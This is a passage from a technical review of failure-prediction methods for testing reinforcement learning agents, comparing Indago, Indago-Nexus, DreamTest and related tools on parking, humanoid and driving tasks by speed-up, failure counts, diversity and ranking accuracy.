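| Humanoid, 2026 | at most 8% | 23% | at least 3 | at least 12 |
| Driving, 2026 | at most 1.4% | 8% | at least 6 | at least 71 |

The 2026 humanoid has the highest hit rate in the table and one of the lowest speed-ups. When Xu and colleagues started the finished agent from logged humanoid poses, it fell over in 6.6% of cases. At that rate, even a perfect predictor could not have given more than a 15-fold speed-up. Because they used a single pool and ran one candidate in 60, the speed-up also could not exceed 60-fold on any task.

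The ceilings explain why no later speed-up comes near 198, let alone 3,100, but not why most of the later results fall so far below their own ceilings or why candidate ranking gained nothing on the 2023 humanoid.

**Number and kind of inputs.** Biagiola and Tonella attribute the humanoid result to its 47 inputs, all continuous, which leave random draws little chance of landing on a dangerous combination. Parking has 24 inputs, most of them discrete. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 humanoid also had many joints with continuous angles, yet it had the largest speed-up of all. For driving, they point to the rules for a valid track, which make random candidates slow to generate. But when they dropped the requirements for a minimum number of curves and at least one sharp curve, candidate ranking found 4 failures instead of 5, not a significant change. Dropping those rules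 also allows easier tracks, so the experiment doesn't show whether slow generation explains the driving result.

Biagiola and Tonella create each starting pose by shifting every number in a fixed standing pose by at most 0.03, which is less than two degrees for a joint angle. The 2018 poses came from an agent in motion and probably varied much more. Less variety may make a predictor less useful, because no predictor can help if all the poses are about equally dangerous. Some poses made with such small shifts must still be considerably more dangerous than others, because Xu and colleagues used shifts of the same size and candidate ranking raised the share of falls from at most 8% to 23%.

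The 2018 predictors learned from more than ten times as many episodes as Indago's. A larger training log probably helps, but log size can't explain the differences between Indago's tasks. The humanoid log contained the most failures and produced the classifier with the highest precision, yet that task showed the smallest gain. Long training also tends to make an agent more reliable, so large logs and low base failure rates usually occur together. None of the three studies varied one while keeping the other fixed.

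**The definition of failure** seems the most likely reason that the predictor showed no gain on the 2023 humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella counted a pose as a failure only if the agent fell in more than half of ten runs, whereas Xu and colleagues ran each pose once and counted any fall. If every pose a predictor selected had a 23% chance of causing a fall, the hit rate Xu and colleagues measured, only about 1.3% of those poses would cause falls in six or more of ten runs. 100 tests would then yield about one failure by Biagiola and Tonella's criterion. A predictor could therefore make falls several times more frequent without finding more failures by that criterion. The two studies used different training logs, so this calculation shows only that their results are compatible.

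The stricter count is reasonable if the tester wants failures that a developer can reproduce. It is less suitable for catastrophic failures, where a 23% chance of a fall is serious enough to count. Bartlett and colleagues also found few failures on this humanoid task, a median of one or two per run even with evolutionary search. They did not run random testing, so a speed-up can't be calculated from their results.

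### Costs outside the episode count

A speed-up measures only the reduction in episodes that the tester runs at the end. It leaves out the earlier work of making the initial conditions adjustable and recording them. Biagiola and Tonella had to modify their simulators so that a program could set each episode's initial conditions. On a real road, a tester can choose the route but not the weather or the behaviour of other drivers.

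The log takes little storage if it holds only initial conditions and outcomes. At fifty numbers per record and four bytes per number, 200,000 humanoid episodes would take up about 40 megabytes. A predictor that learns from individual steps, like the one Xu and colleagues built, needs far more. The 2018 humanoid trained for between 250 and 300 million steps and received 67 observed values at each one, so storing the observations alone would take about 70 gigabytes. Either way, the developers must decide before training starts to keep the records.

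Training a predictor takes minutes to hours. Xu and colleagues trained an Indago-style classifier in under ten minutes, and their own model in 20 minutes to an hour. They also averaged the scores of ten models, which multiplies the training time by ten. Tuning can take longer than the final training run. Xu and colleagues allowed 60 trials to choose settings, and Biagiola and Tonella trained 360 classifiers for each task.

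Whether a failure predictor saves time after training and tuning depends on how long each episode takes and how many failures the tester wants to find. In the 2026 parking results, random testing needed about 100 episodes per failure and candidate ranking needed about 25, so ranking saved about 75. If an episode takes ten seconds, that saves twelve and a half minutes per failure, so finding one failure is enough to make up for ten minutes of classifier training. If an episode takes one second, the tester has to find eight. Sixty tuning trials of ten minutes each would raise the number needed at ten seconds per episode to 48.

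For the 2018 humanoid, this overhead is trivial compared with a 77-hour wait. It is not trivial if the agent comes without a log, as one bought from a supplier might. The tester could get a log by training a similar agent from scratch, but that would take about 275,000 episodes, whereas random testing finds a fall every 110,000. Candidate ranking would then need fewer episodes in total than random testing only if the tester wanted to find at least three falls. In racing, where random testing finds a crash about every 1,000 episodes, the tester would have to find about 270 crashes before the new log reduced the total number of episodes. The new agent's failures would also be useful only if the supplied agent shared its weaknesses.

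## Can guided search find more failures, and more varied ones, than ranking random candidates?

Guided search finds more failures than candidate ranking on some tasks and fewer on others. Candidate ranking can only pick from randomly drawn initial conditions, while guided search changes an existing initial condition step by step to raise the predictor's score. In Biagiola and Tonella's tests, the search that found the most failures found many that closely resembled each other.

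### How Indago searches

Indago has two search methods. Both score thousands of initial conditions with the predictor, then run the agent only on the final result. The simpler one, hill climbing, has four steps:

1. Start from one initial condition.
2. Make several copies and change each one, rejecting any change that breaks the rules for a valid test.
3. Score the copies and the original.
4. Keep whichever has the highest score and return to step 2, until time runs out.

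The other method, a genetic algorithm, works on a population of initial conditions. In each round it picks high-scoring pairs, sometimes swaps parts between them, changes the results and keeps the best. It also replaces the lowest-scoring members with new ones so the population doesn't stagnate.

Either method can start from random initial conditions or from failures recorded in the training log. Each can alter a parameter at random or use the gradient of the predictor's score, which shows how quickly the score rises or falls as each input changes. When it uses the gradient, Indago alters the input with the largest gradient, in the direction that raises the score.

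Biagiola and Tonella illustrate this with a parking test in which an earlier version of the agent failed:

[20, 0.0, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]

The target is space 20, and the numbers in braces are the spaces that other cars occupy, including the one next to the target. The agent's car starts in the centre of the lot with a heading of 0.0, on a scale where 1.0 is a full turn. Suppose the finished agent now parks successfully from here, and the gradient is largest, and positive, for the heading. Indago increases the heading by a random amount, say to 0.5:

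[20, 0.5, {3, 5, 6, 8, 13, 19}, (0.0, 0.0)]

The car now faces away from its target and must turn around before parking beside another car, which may be enough to make the finished agent fail.

Indago still has to score the new version, because a gradient describes the effect of only very small changes, and half a turn is a large change. The heading scale also wraps around, so headings of 0.99 and 0.0 point in almost the same direction, but the predictor receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale.

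### How many failures the searches found

Biagiola and Tonella compared random testing, candidate ranking and eight variants of guided search, which combine two search methods, two kinds of starting point and two ways of choosing changes. They gave the searches as much time per test as ranking. The experiment took 210,000 episodes. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests, over ten repetitions.

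| Method | Starting points | Changes | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate ranking | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | Recorded failures | Random | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing | Random | Gradient | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing | Recorded failures | Gradient | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | Random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
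| Genetic algorithm | Recorded failures | Random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Genetic algorithm | Random | Gradient | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | Recorded failures | Gradient | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic algorithm found the most failures on all three tasks when it started from recorded failures and used gradients to choose changes. When it started from random points, it clearly beat ranking only on the humanoid task, where one variant found 4 failures and ranking found 1. The best random-start variant found 6 failures in driving, compared with 5 for ranking, and 8 in parking, compared with 13 for ranking.

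Much of the gain in parking and driving therefore came from the recorded failures. In parking, re-running recorded failures unchanged produced 31 failures, more than any search did.

Biagiola and Tonella also checked that the searches had not built impossible tests, such as tracks with turns too sharp for the car to follow. They resumed each agent's training on the failures that each method had found, and in every case the agent learned to succeed. The failures were therefore due to weaknesses in the agents. The researchers did not report whether the extra training made the agents safer elsewhere.

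### When search beats ranking

Biagiola and Tonella suggest that search is most useful when the initial conditions have many continuous inputs, as with the humanoid, or must follow complicated rules, as in driving. They consider both kinds hard for ranking. Search can help with complicated rules because a small change to a valid track, for instance, often leaves it valid. In parking, which has neither difficulty, hill climbing only matched ranking.

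Xu and colleagues also ran both kinds of search on these tasks, with 50 tests per method, and their results don't fit this explanation. Both searches started from recorded failures, and the counts exclude exact repeats of failures in the log. The table gives their averages for an Indago-style classifier and for their own predictor, which simulates whole episodes and here averages the scores of ten models.

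| Task | Predictor | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Classifier | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Parking | Simulated episodes | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | Classifier | 11.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Humanoid | Simulated episodes | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Driving | Classifier | 4.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Driving | Simulated episodes | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Search helped most in parking, where the explanation predicts the smallest gain, and made little difference on the humanoid. In driving, ranking with the better predictor found more than twice as many new failures as either search, largely because the searches kept finding failures already in the log. Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, whether or not it was new, so their total of 42 for driving may include many repeats.

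The searches may have done better in parking partly because they could score up to 5,000 candidates for each test, while ranking had only 60. They had the same advantage in driving, which makes their poor results there more striking. Hill climbing also took 30 to 40 hours in driving, compared with less than half an hour for ranking, because it kept failing to turn a recorded track into another valid one. Testers with a new task can't yet tell from the type of initial condition which method will work better, so they have good reason to try both on a small budget.

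### Other ways to use recorded failures

In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) generated new tests from recorded failures without searching. They fitted a Gaussian mixture (a probability distribution made of several overlapping bell curves) to the failures and drew new initial conditions from it. They tested this on simulated cars that had learned to brake for an obstacle. The first task varied only the car's initial speed, and the second also varied the size, position and friction of a patch on the road.

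They compared the mixture with random testing, with a predictor that ranked candidates, and with a combination that alternated between the predictor and the mixture. Whenever a test chosen by the predictor ended in a failure, the combined method added that failure to the mixture's data. The table shows the average number of episodes per failure, over 100 failures.

| Task | Random testing | Predictor | Mixture | Both |
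|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Speed and road patch | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The predictor's speed-ups of about 1,800 and 620 times are much closer to the 2018 results than to those for parking, walking and driving, probably because these braking agents also failed very rarely. The mixture alone did badly on the first task. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to recorded failures that were far from those of the finished agent. Once the predictor had found a few of the finished agent's failures, the mixture could generate more like them, so the combination needed half as many episodes as the predictor alone.

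The paper's main addition is this ability to learn during testing, which plain candidate ranking lacks. But a mixture that moves towards known failures will tend to produce more of the same kind. Vardhan and Sztipanovits did not measure variety, so their 100 failures could have had a single cause.

The method may also be hard to extend to more complicated tasks. The braking tasks had very few inputs, while the humanoid task has 47. With that many inputs, each bell curve of the type the method uses would need 1,128 numbers to describe its shape alone, but Indago's log held only 270 humanoid failures.

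*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, a tool that searches over whole episodes instead of initial conditions. Its genetic algorithm cuts two recorded episodes at points where the agent's situation is similar and joins the start of one to the end of the other. It also alters a single moment in an episode and runs the agent from there. Three measures guide the search: low reward, low certainty in the agent's choice of actions, and a high failure probability according to a learned classifier.

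On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789. On Mountain Car, where the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390. These gains of 32% and 19% do not count the random episodes STARLA starts from as part of its testing budget. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted those episodes, the gains fell to 25% and 11%.

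Neither task tests the search for rare failures, because the agent already failed in about 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes under random testing. Even a perfect method could have found only about three times as many failures in Cart-Pole and eight times as many in Mountain Car. A joined episode may also contain actions that the agent would not choose on its own. When the agent departed from the planned episode, the researchers steered it back by replacing its actual observation with the recorded one. They argue that the two observations were usually very similar, but a failure that depends on this substitution is weaker evidence than one that follows from an initial condition alone.

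### More failures or more kinds of failure

Finding many crashes with the same cause teaches a tester little more than finding one. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing should aim to find informative and varied faults rather than as many as possible.

To measure variety, Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failures from all their methods and sorted them into clusters of similar ones. They did this once for the initial conditions and once for the trajectories, which record the car's position or the humanoid's height over time. Coverage is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy measures how evenly the method's failures are spread over the clusters:

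entropy = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ / log₂ *k*

Here *k* is the number of clusters and *q*ᵢ is the share of the method's failures in cluster *i*. If there are two clusters and ten failures, the entropy is 100% for an even split and 47% for a nine-to-one split, although coverage is complete in both cases.

The next table compares ranking with the two searches that used recorded failures and gradient-chosen changes.

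| Task | Method | Failures | Entropy of initial conditions | Entropy of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Ranking | 13 | 0% | 23% |
| Parking | Genetic algorithm | 27 | 2% | 29% |
| Parking | Hill climbing | 13 | 93% | 59% |
| Humanoid | Ranking | 1 | 13% | 0% |
| Humanoid | Genetic algorithm | 4 | 25% | 44% |
| Humanoid | Hill climbing | 3 | 56% | 54% |
| Driving | Ranking | 5 | 55% | 38% |
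| Driving | Genetic algorithm | 42 | 98% | 13% |
| Driving | Hill climbing | 11 | 84% | 87% |

Hill climbing found fewer failures than the genetic algorithm, but generally more varied ones. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing, and would use the genetic algorithm only if the number of failures mattered more than their variety. The difference in variety is probably because hill climbing stays fairly close to its starting point, so different recorded failures lead to different new ones. A genetic algorithm mixes its starting points, and the highest-scoring ones come to dominate.

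### Searching for failure and difference together

Indago varies its tests indirectly, through its starting points. Bartlett and colleagues built a version, Indago-Nexus, that also searches for variety directly, using a genetic algorithm to increase both the predicted chance of failure and the distance from tests already chosen. One measure of this distance is the average difference between the new test's inputs and those of each earlier test.

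These goals can conflict, so there may be no single best candidate. Suppose a search produces four:

| Candidate | Predicted failure | Distance from earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 5 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 |
| D | 0.7 | 4 |

B is better than D on both goals, which rules out D. A, B and C form the Pareto front: any candidate that beats one of them on one goal does worse on the other. B is the knee point, the candidate with the best trade-off. Moving from B to A gains a little predicted failure but loses most of the distance, and moving from B to C gains a little distance but loses most of the predicted failure.

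When the search stops making progress, Indago-Nexus adds the knee point to its list of tests and starts again with a new population. It runs the agent only after completing the list.

Bartlett and colleagues compared Indago-Nexus with Indago's genetic algorithm over 50 repetitions, counting each cluster of trajectories as one kind of failure. In parking, Indago-Nexus found fewer failures than Indago (a median of 10, compared with 14.5) but more kinds (7, compared with 5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds and Indago found 3, although the number varied widely between repetitions. On the humanoid, both found one kind.

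The benefit of choosing the knee point also depended on the task. In parking, always choosing the candidate with the highest predicted failure found only 7 failures, of 4 kinds. In driving, the same rule found 6 kinds, slightly more than choosing the knee point did.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than Indago. But Indago's times were almost identical across the 50 repetitions, which suggests that they mainly reflect a fixed search time rather than how hard the failures were to find.

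The comparison leaves out Indago's hill climbing, the variant its authors recommend for variety, so it doesn't show that a second goal works better than starting from varied recorded failures. In Xu and colleagues' parking tests, Indago-Nexus found 5.7 new failures, about the same as the 5.4 and 4.8 that Indago's two searches found with a similar classifier.

### What counts as a different failure

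All these counts depend on how researchers define a kind of failure. The genetic algorithm's driving failures vary greatly by initial condition (98% entropy) but little by trajectory (13%), because the car mostly left differently shaped tracks in a similar way. Indago-Nexus measures the distance between initial conditions because this doesn't require running the agent, but distant initial conditions may still lead to similar failures.

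Trajectories are closer to what a developer cares about. Biagiola and Tonella found one parking failure in which the car ran out of time before lining up with the space, and another in which it hit the neighboring car. These probably need different fixes. But clustering by trajectory can also separate failures that belong together. Two cars that make the same steering mistake at opposite ends of the lot have very different positions over time. The researchers also pad short trajectories with zeros to make them all the same length, so two similar falls can look different if one happens later.

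The number of clusters matters too. Biagiola and Tonella, and later Bartlett and colleagues, chose it with a standard score for how well separated the clusters are. For the initial conditions in parking, the published figures imply just two clusters, because ranking's failures had zero entropy, so they were all in one cluster, and that was 50% of the number of clusters. Hill climbing's entropy of 93% there means only that it found failures from both clusters in fairly equal numbers.

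Xu and colleagues instead repeated their comparison with every number of clusters from 2 to 40. Their predictor covered the most clusters over most of that range, but in driving, several simpler predictors covered more when the number of clusters was small. A comparison using only one number of clusters could therefore have favoured either their predictor or a simpler one.

Mazouni and colleagues have the tester choose which features of behaviour matter before the search, so failures don't have to be clustered afterwards. Their approach, quality-diversity search, can divide the possible behaviours into a grid and keep, for each cell, the test in which the agent earned the least reward. They report more varied faults than an existing testing tool found on the same budget. However, the method has to run the agent on every candidate test to see how it behaves, and a failure predictor is meant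 to avoid those runs.

Retraining the agent on one failure and checking whether another disappears would test more directly whether the two share a cause. Biagiola and Tonella retrained their agents on all the failures from a given method together, so we can't tell from their results how many separate weaknesses the searches found.

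## Which kind of predictor ranks failures best?

Xu and colleagues compared six predictors on parking, humanoid and driving tasks, and their own, DreamTest, ranked failures best on all three. DreamTest simulates a whole episode before it gives a score. The other five score the initial condition directly, and the second-best predictor varied by task. They did not test boosted trees, which also score the initial condition directly and may do about as well as DreamTest in parking.

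### Predictors that score the initial condition directly

Two of the five direct predictors are Indago's neural classifier and near-miss regressor. The other three are older statistical models that researchers had already used to test driving systems:

- **Kriging** estimates the risk of an initial condition from the outcomes of similar ones, and gives the most similar the most weight.
- **A polynomial model** gives a weight to each input and to products of inputs. It can learn, for example, that a certain starting angle is riskier the further left the car starts.
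- **A radial basis function network** uses 25 to 200 reference points and scores an initial condition by its distance from each.

Xu and colleagues gave every predictor the same episodes and the same number of tuning trials. The table shows each predictor's AUPRC on held-out episodes, averaged over ten splits of the log.

| Predictor | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
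| Near-miss regressor | 0.048 | 0.136 | 0.197 |
| Radial basis functions | 0.054 | 0.170 | 0.239 |
| Kriging | 0.058 | 0.152 | 0.242 |
| Polynomial | 0.058 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| Neural classifier | 0.074 | 0.153 | 0.213 |
| DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |

Among the direct predictors, the neural classifier did best in parking and the polynomial did best on the other two tasks. The polynomial's simplicity may have helped, since the logs contain few failures. On the humanoid task, it has fewer than 1,200 weights to learn, while the neural classifier has nearly 4,800. But most of the gaps between direct predictors are small. In parking, the classifier led the next best by 0.016, and its score varied by more than that from one split to another.

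Bartlett, Liem and Panichella also compared five direct predictors on these tasks in *Surrogate reloaded* (2026), a follow-up to their work on Indago-Nexus. Xu and colleagues report that the best predictor again depended on the task.

A year earlier, four bachelor's students supervised by Panichella and Bartlett had each tried a replacement for Indago's neural classifier on the parking task. Van den Wildenberg (*Surrogate Reloaded*, 2025) used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. Ramai (*XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025) used boosted trees, which are small decision trees added in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Braszczyński (*Surrogate Reloaded*, 2025) converted the inputs into a small picture of the car park and used a convolutional network, a type used to recognise images. Montero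 González (*Surrogate Reloaded*, 2025) used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one.

Each student used the new model to guide Indago's genetic algorithm and compared the number of failures found with the original classifier's result of about 15 in 50 runs.

| Replacement model | Failures found, compared with Indago's classifier |
|---|---|
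| Recurrent network | 16% more |
| Boosted trees | 18% more |
| Bayesian neural network | 28% more |
| Convolutional network | 72% more |

These gains are probably overstated. Ramai points out that the boosted trees were tuned much more than the classifier they were compared with. Braszczyński chose between promising networks partly by running the agent on the tests they produced, and van den Wildenberg chose whichever of five networks found the most failures. Van den Wildenberg's search also started from recorded failures, and its count of failures found did not exclude repeats.

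The theses also suggest that accuracy on held-out episodes is a poor guide to how many failures a search will find. Ramai's trees were far more accurate than Indago's classifier, with a precision of 44% compared with 10%, yet they found only 18% more failures. Montero González's network found 28% more without a significant improvement in AUROC. (Biagiola and Tonella's figure of 24% for this classifier was for the best of many training runs.)

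### Learning from every step

A direct predictor is trained only on how each logged episode ended. Van den Wildenberg tried to use the recorded steps too, by training the recurrent network on the car's path. But at test time the network receives only the starting position, because the agent has not yet run. Longer paths made the predictions worse. Of the 15 best versions, 11 used only two steps of each path and none used 32. Van den Wildenberg suggests that the network learned to rely on signs of failure that appear late in the episode and are missing at test time.

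DreamTest deals with this problem by predicting the missing steps with a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes in response to an agent's actions. Xu and colleagues adapted a type called a recurrent state-space model, which other researchers had used to train agents inside simulated episodes. At each step, the model summarizes the episode so far as a set of numbers. It calculates some of them from the previous step and draws the rest at random, so the same initial condition can lead to different episodes.

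For each logged episode, DreamTest needs the initial condition and outcome, along with the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. It learns to predict five things from the summary:

- the agent's next observation
- the next reward
- the agent's next action
- the chance that the episode ends at this step
- the chance that the episode is a failure, if it ends here

The model's failure prediction is trained only on the last step of each episode. Otherwise, the model would learn to treat an ordinary moment as a failure because the car crashed a hundred steps later.

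During training, the model receives the recorded observation at every step, but no recording exists for an untested initial condition. The model therefore estimates the random part of the summary both with and without the current observation, and training penalises the difference between the two estimates. Another penalty makes the same comparison several steps ahead, but tuning set it to zero for parking.

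To simulate an episode from a new initial condition, DreamTest follows these steps:

1. Convert the initial condition into a starting summary.
2. Predict the agent's next action.
3. Update the summary, using the predicted action and the initial condition. Including the initial condition every time keeps the shape of a track available when the car reaches a bend.
4. Predict the chance that the episode ends here and the chance that such an ending is a failure.
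5. Return to step 2, unless the episode has almost certainly ended or has reached the maximum length.

Xu and colleagues call the result an imagined rollout. DreamTest produces several at once for each initial condition, without running the simulator or the agent.

### The failure score

Let *d*ₜ be the predicted chance that the episode ends at step *t*, if it gets that far, and let *y*ₜ be the predicted chance that an ending there is a failure. The chance that the episode lasts until step *t* and then ends is

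*w*ₜ = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)…(1 − *d*ₜ₋₁) *d*ₜ

DreamTest multiplies each failure prediction by this chance, adds up the results and averages the totals over *K* simulated episodes:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ Σₜ *w*ₖₜ *y*ₖₜ

Suppose a simulated car drives along a straight at step 1, reaches a sharp bend at step 2 and approaches the finish at step 3, where the simulation stops.

| Step | Chance of ending here, if reached (*d*) | Weight (*w*) | Predicted failure (*y*) | *w* × *y* |
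|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The extra 0.18 at step 3 is the chance that the episode would have continued. DreamTest adds it to the last step so that the weights sum to 1. The score for this simulated episode is 0.005 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.455, and most of it comes from the bend.

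Simpler rules would give very different scores: 0.8 for the highest failure prediction, 0.2 for the last and 0.35 for the average. Xu and colleagues tried all three rules, and each ranked failures significantly worse on every task. Using the highest prediction cut the AUPRC in parking from 0.156 to 0.039, not much better than a random ranking. This is probably because the failure prediction learns only from final steps, so a high value means little at a step where the episode is unlikely to end. Averaging over several simulated episodes also helped, most in driving, where using only one lowered the AUPRC from 0.393 to 0.283.

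### How accurate the rankings are

DreamTest's lead over the direct predictors was statistically significant in every comparison except against the polynomial on the humanoid task (*p* = 0.074). DreamTest also had the highest average AUPRC on all three tasks when Xu and colleagues judged the predictors by how the finished agent performed from the logged initial conditions. Its AUPRC was then 97% higher than the best direct predictor's in parking, 12% higher on the humanoid task and 39% higher in driving.

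DreamTest's lead in parking might disappear against boosted trees. Ramai's trees used only initial conditions and outcomes, yet their AUROC of 0.820 was almost the same as DreamTest's 0.832. They also caught 52.5% of failures with a precision of 44%. If those failures were spread evenly through the trees' selections, the AUPRC would be at least 0.23, well above DreamTest's 0.156. The two studies used different parts of the parking log, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Indago's classifier had a similar AUROC in both (0.687 for Ramai and 0.648 for Xu and colleagues), which suggests that the two tests were similarly difficult. Running both predictors on the same episodes would be an easy way to find out which ranks failures better.

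Xu and colleagues also tested the predictors on five sets of unusual initial conditions.

| Test set | DreamTest's AUPRC | Best direct predictor's AUPRC | DreamTest's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, target spaces not used in training | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
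| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| Driving, 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

DreamTest had the highest AUPRC on all five sets, although its lead was not significant for the new target spaces or the 5% most unusual torso heights. Several of its AUPRC values were higher than on ordinary episodes, probably only because agents fail more often from difficult initial conditions, which raises AUPRC. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the failure rate, fell slightly on the humanoid and driving sets.

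The AUROC fell most for new target spaces, to 0.63. Indago's neural classifier scored 0.43 on these, worse than guessing. One reason may be that the inputs describe the target only as a number from 1 to 20. The spaces form two rows of ten, and the number alone doesn't show which spaces face each other. A predictor trained without any examples that have space 14 as the target therefore has little information about that space.

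### Why a low AUPRC is still useful

DreamTest's best AUPRC on ordinary episodes is 0.393, far below a perfect 1, but AUPRC covers the whole ranking, including failures that the predictor puts in 500th or 2,000th place. A tester with 50 runs won't reach those, so only the number of failures near the top matters to them.

In parking, random testing found a failure in about 1% of runs, so a pool of 3,000 candidates would contain about 30 failures. A perfect predictor would rank all 30 in the top 50. Ranking with DreamTest missed most of them, but it found 6.6 new failures in 50 runs, about thirteen times as many as the 0.5 found by random testing.

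The AUPRC for driving probably overstates the predictor's performance in this kind of search, because the finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks but at most 1.4% of newly drawn ones.

### Counting only new failures

A search that starts from recorded failures can find failures by resubmitting their initial conditions. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if its initial conditions differed from those of every recorded failure after all inputs were rounded to four decimal places. This rule is lenient because a recorded failure with the car's heading changed by a thousandth of a turn counts as new.

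The next table shows the best result for DreamTest and for the direct predictors, in new failures per 50 runs. Each predictor is an average of ten separately trained models.

| Task | DreamTest | Best direct predictor | Gain | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (neural classifier, genetic algorithm) | 29% | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (neural classifier, hill climbing) | 22% | 0.10 |
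| Driving | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (radial basis functions, ranking) | 79% | 0.005 |

The gain on the humanoid task is not statistically significant. All the figures are also based on the best search method for each predictor, which a tester would not know in advance.

Averaging ten models sometimes mattered more than the choice of predictor. A single DreamTest model found at most 10.2 new failures in parking and 12.7 on the humanoid task, while ten averaged neural classifiers found 11.2 and 17.6. A tester who already uses Indago can therefore get a large improvement by training its classifier ten times and averaging the ten models. The training takes less than 100 minutes.

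Ten DreamTest models take a little over three hours to train for parking or the humanoid and about ten hours for driving. Scoring 3,000 candidates then takes about 30 seconds. In driving, ranking with ten DreamTest models needed 4.1 runs per new failure, compared with 7.8 for ten neural classifiers. If a run takes 30 seconds, DreamTest saves just under two minutes per failure, so the tester would have to find at least 270 failures to make up for the longer training. If a run takes ten minutes, as one on a real vehicle might, about 14 failures would be enough.

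### When a more accurate predictor found fewer failures

In driving, DreamTest did badly with the genetic algorithm, even though it ranked failures better than any other predictor. On average, 36.8 of its 50 tests ended in failure, but 33.0 of those were exact repeats of recorded failures. The other 3.8 were new and fell into an average of 1.1 clusters of similar behaviour, compared with 4.8 clusters for ranking. The near-miss regressor, the least accurate predictor in driving, found 6.7 new failures with the same search.

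Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest correctly gave high scores to the recorded failures and the tracks most like them, so the search mostly stayed near them. Less accurate predictors gave noisier scores, which may have pushed the search towards unfamiliar tracks by accident.

If so, the problem lies in the search's objective. It favoured situations where the agent was likely to fail, which include recorded failures that are of no use to a tester who already knows about them. Checking each candidate against the log before running it would have avoided all 33 repeats with almost no extra work. The search might still have submitted near-copies, so it would also need a reward for distance from known failures, like the one Indago-Nexus uses for distance from earlier tests.

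### What simulating the episode adds

Unlike the direct predictors, DreamTest learns from every recorded step and simulates the episode before scoring. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xu and colleagues tested a version that kept the trained world model but skipped the simulation. In this version, a linear classifier predicted failure from the model's internal representation of the initial condition. They also tested a version that stopped the simulated episodes halfway. The table shows the AUPRC for each version.

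| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct predictor | 0.074 | 0.178 | 0.263 |
| DreamTest without simulation | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| DreamTest with half-length simulation | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |

Simulation made almost no difference on the humanoid task. Xu and colleagues think this is because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot keeps its balance. The outcome of a parking or driving episode depends more on what the agent does after the start.

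In parking, more than half of DreamTest's lead over the best direct predictor remained when simulation was removed, so much of the lead seems to come from learning from every step. The benefit of simulation is only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

Driving shows the largest benefit from simulation, but the drop from 0.393 to 0.177 without it probably exaggerates that benefit. The version without simulation did worse than an ordinary polynomial with no access to the recorded steps (0.263), which suggests that the linear classifier was a poor substitute for simulation. The full model still beats the polynomial by a large margin.

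On the humanoid task, stopping the simulation halfway gave a lower AUPRC than not simulating at all, even though half an episode can't contain less information than none. This is probably because DreamTest's failure prediction learns only from final steps, and 93% of humanoid episodes run to the time limit, so the model has rarely been trained on steps like those halfway through.

The simulated episodes don't have to be very realistic to be useful. In driving, their average error after 30 steps was 0.55 on a standardised scale, only slightly better than the 0.60 from predicting the average recorded episode. The simulated car also sometimes continued past the point where the real one crashed, which lowers the failure scores but can leave their order unchanged.

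The simulation also uses an imitation of the agent. The imitation reproduced the real agent's actions fairly well in parking, accounting for 82% of their variation, but less well in driving (64%), where the real agent steers using camera images. Because it learns from the training log, it also reproduces behavior from earlier checkpoints, including mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes. Xu and colleagues propose using the real agent's policy instead.

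## When do a weaker agent's failures stop predicting a stronger agent's?

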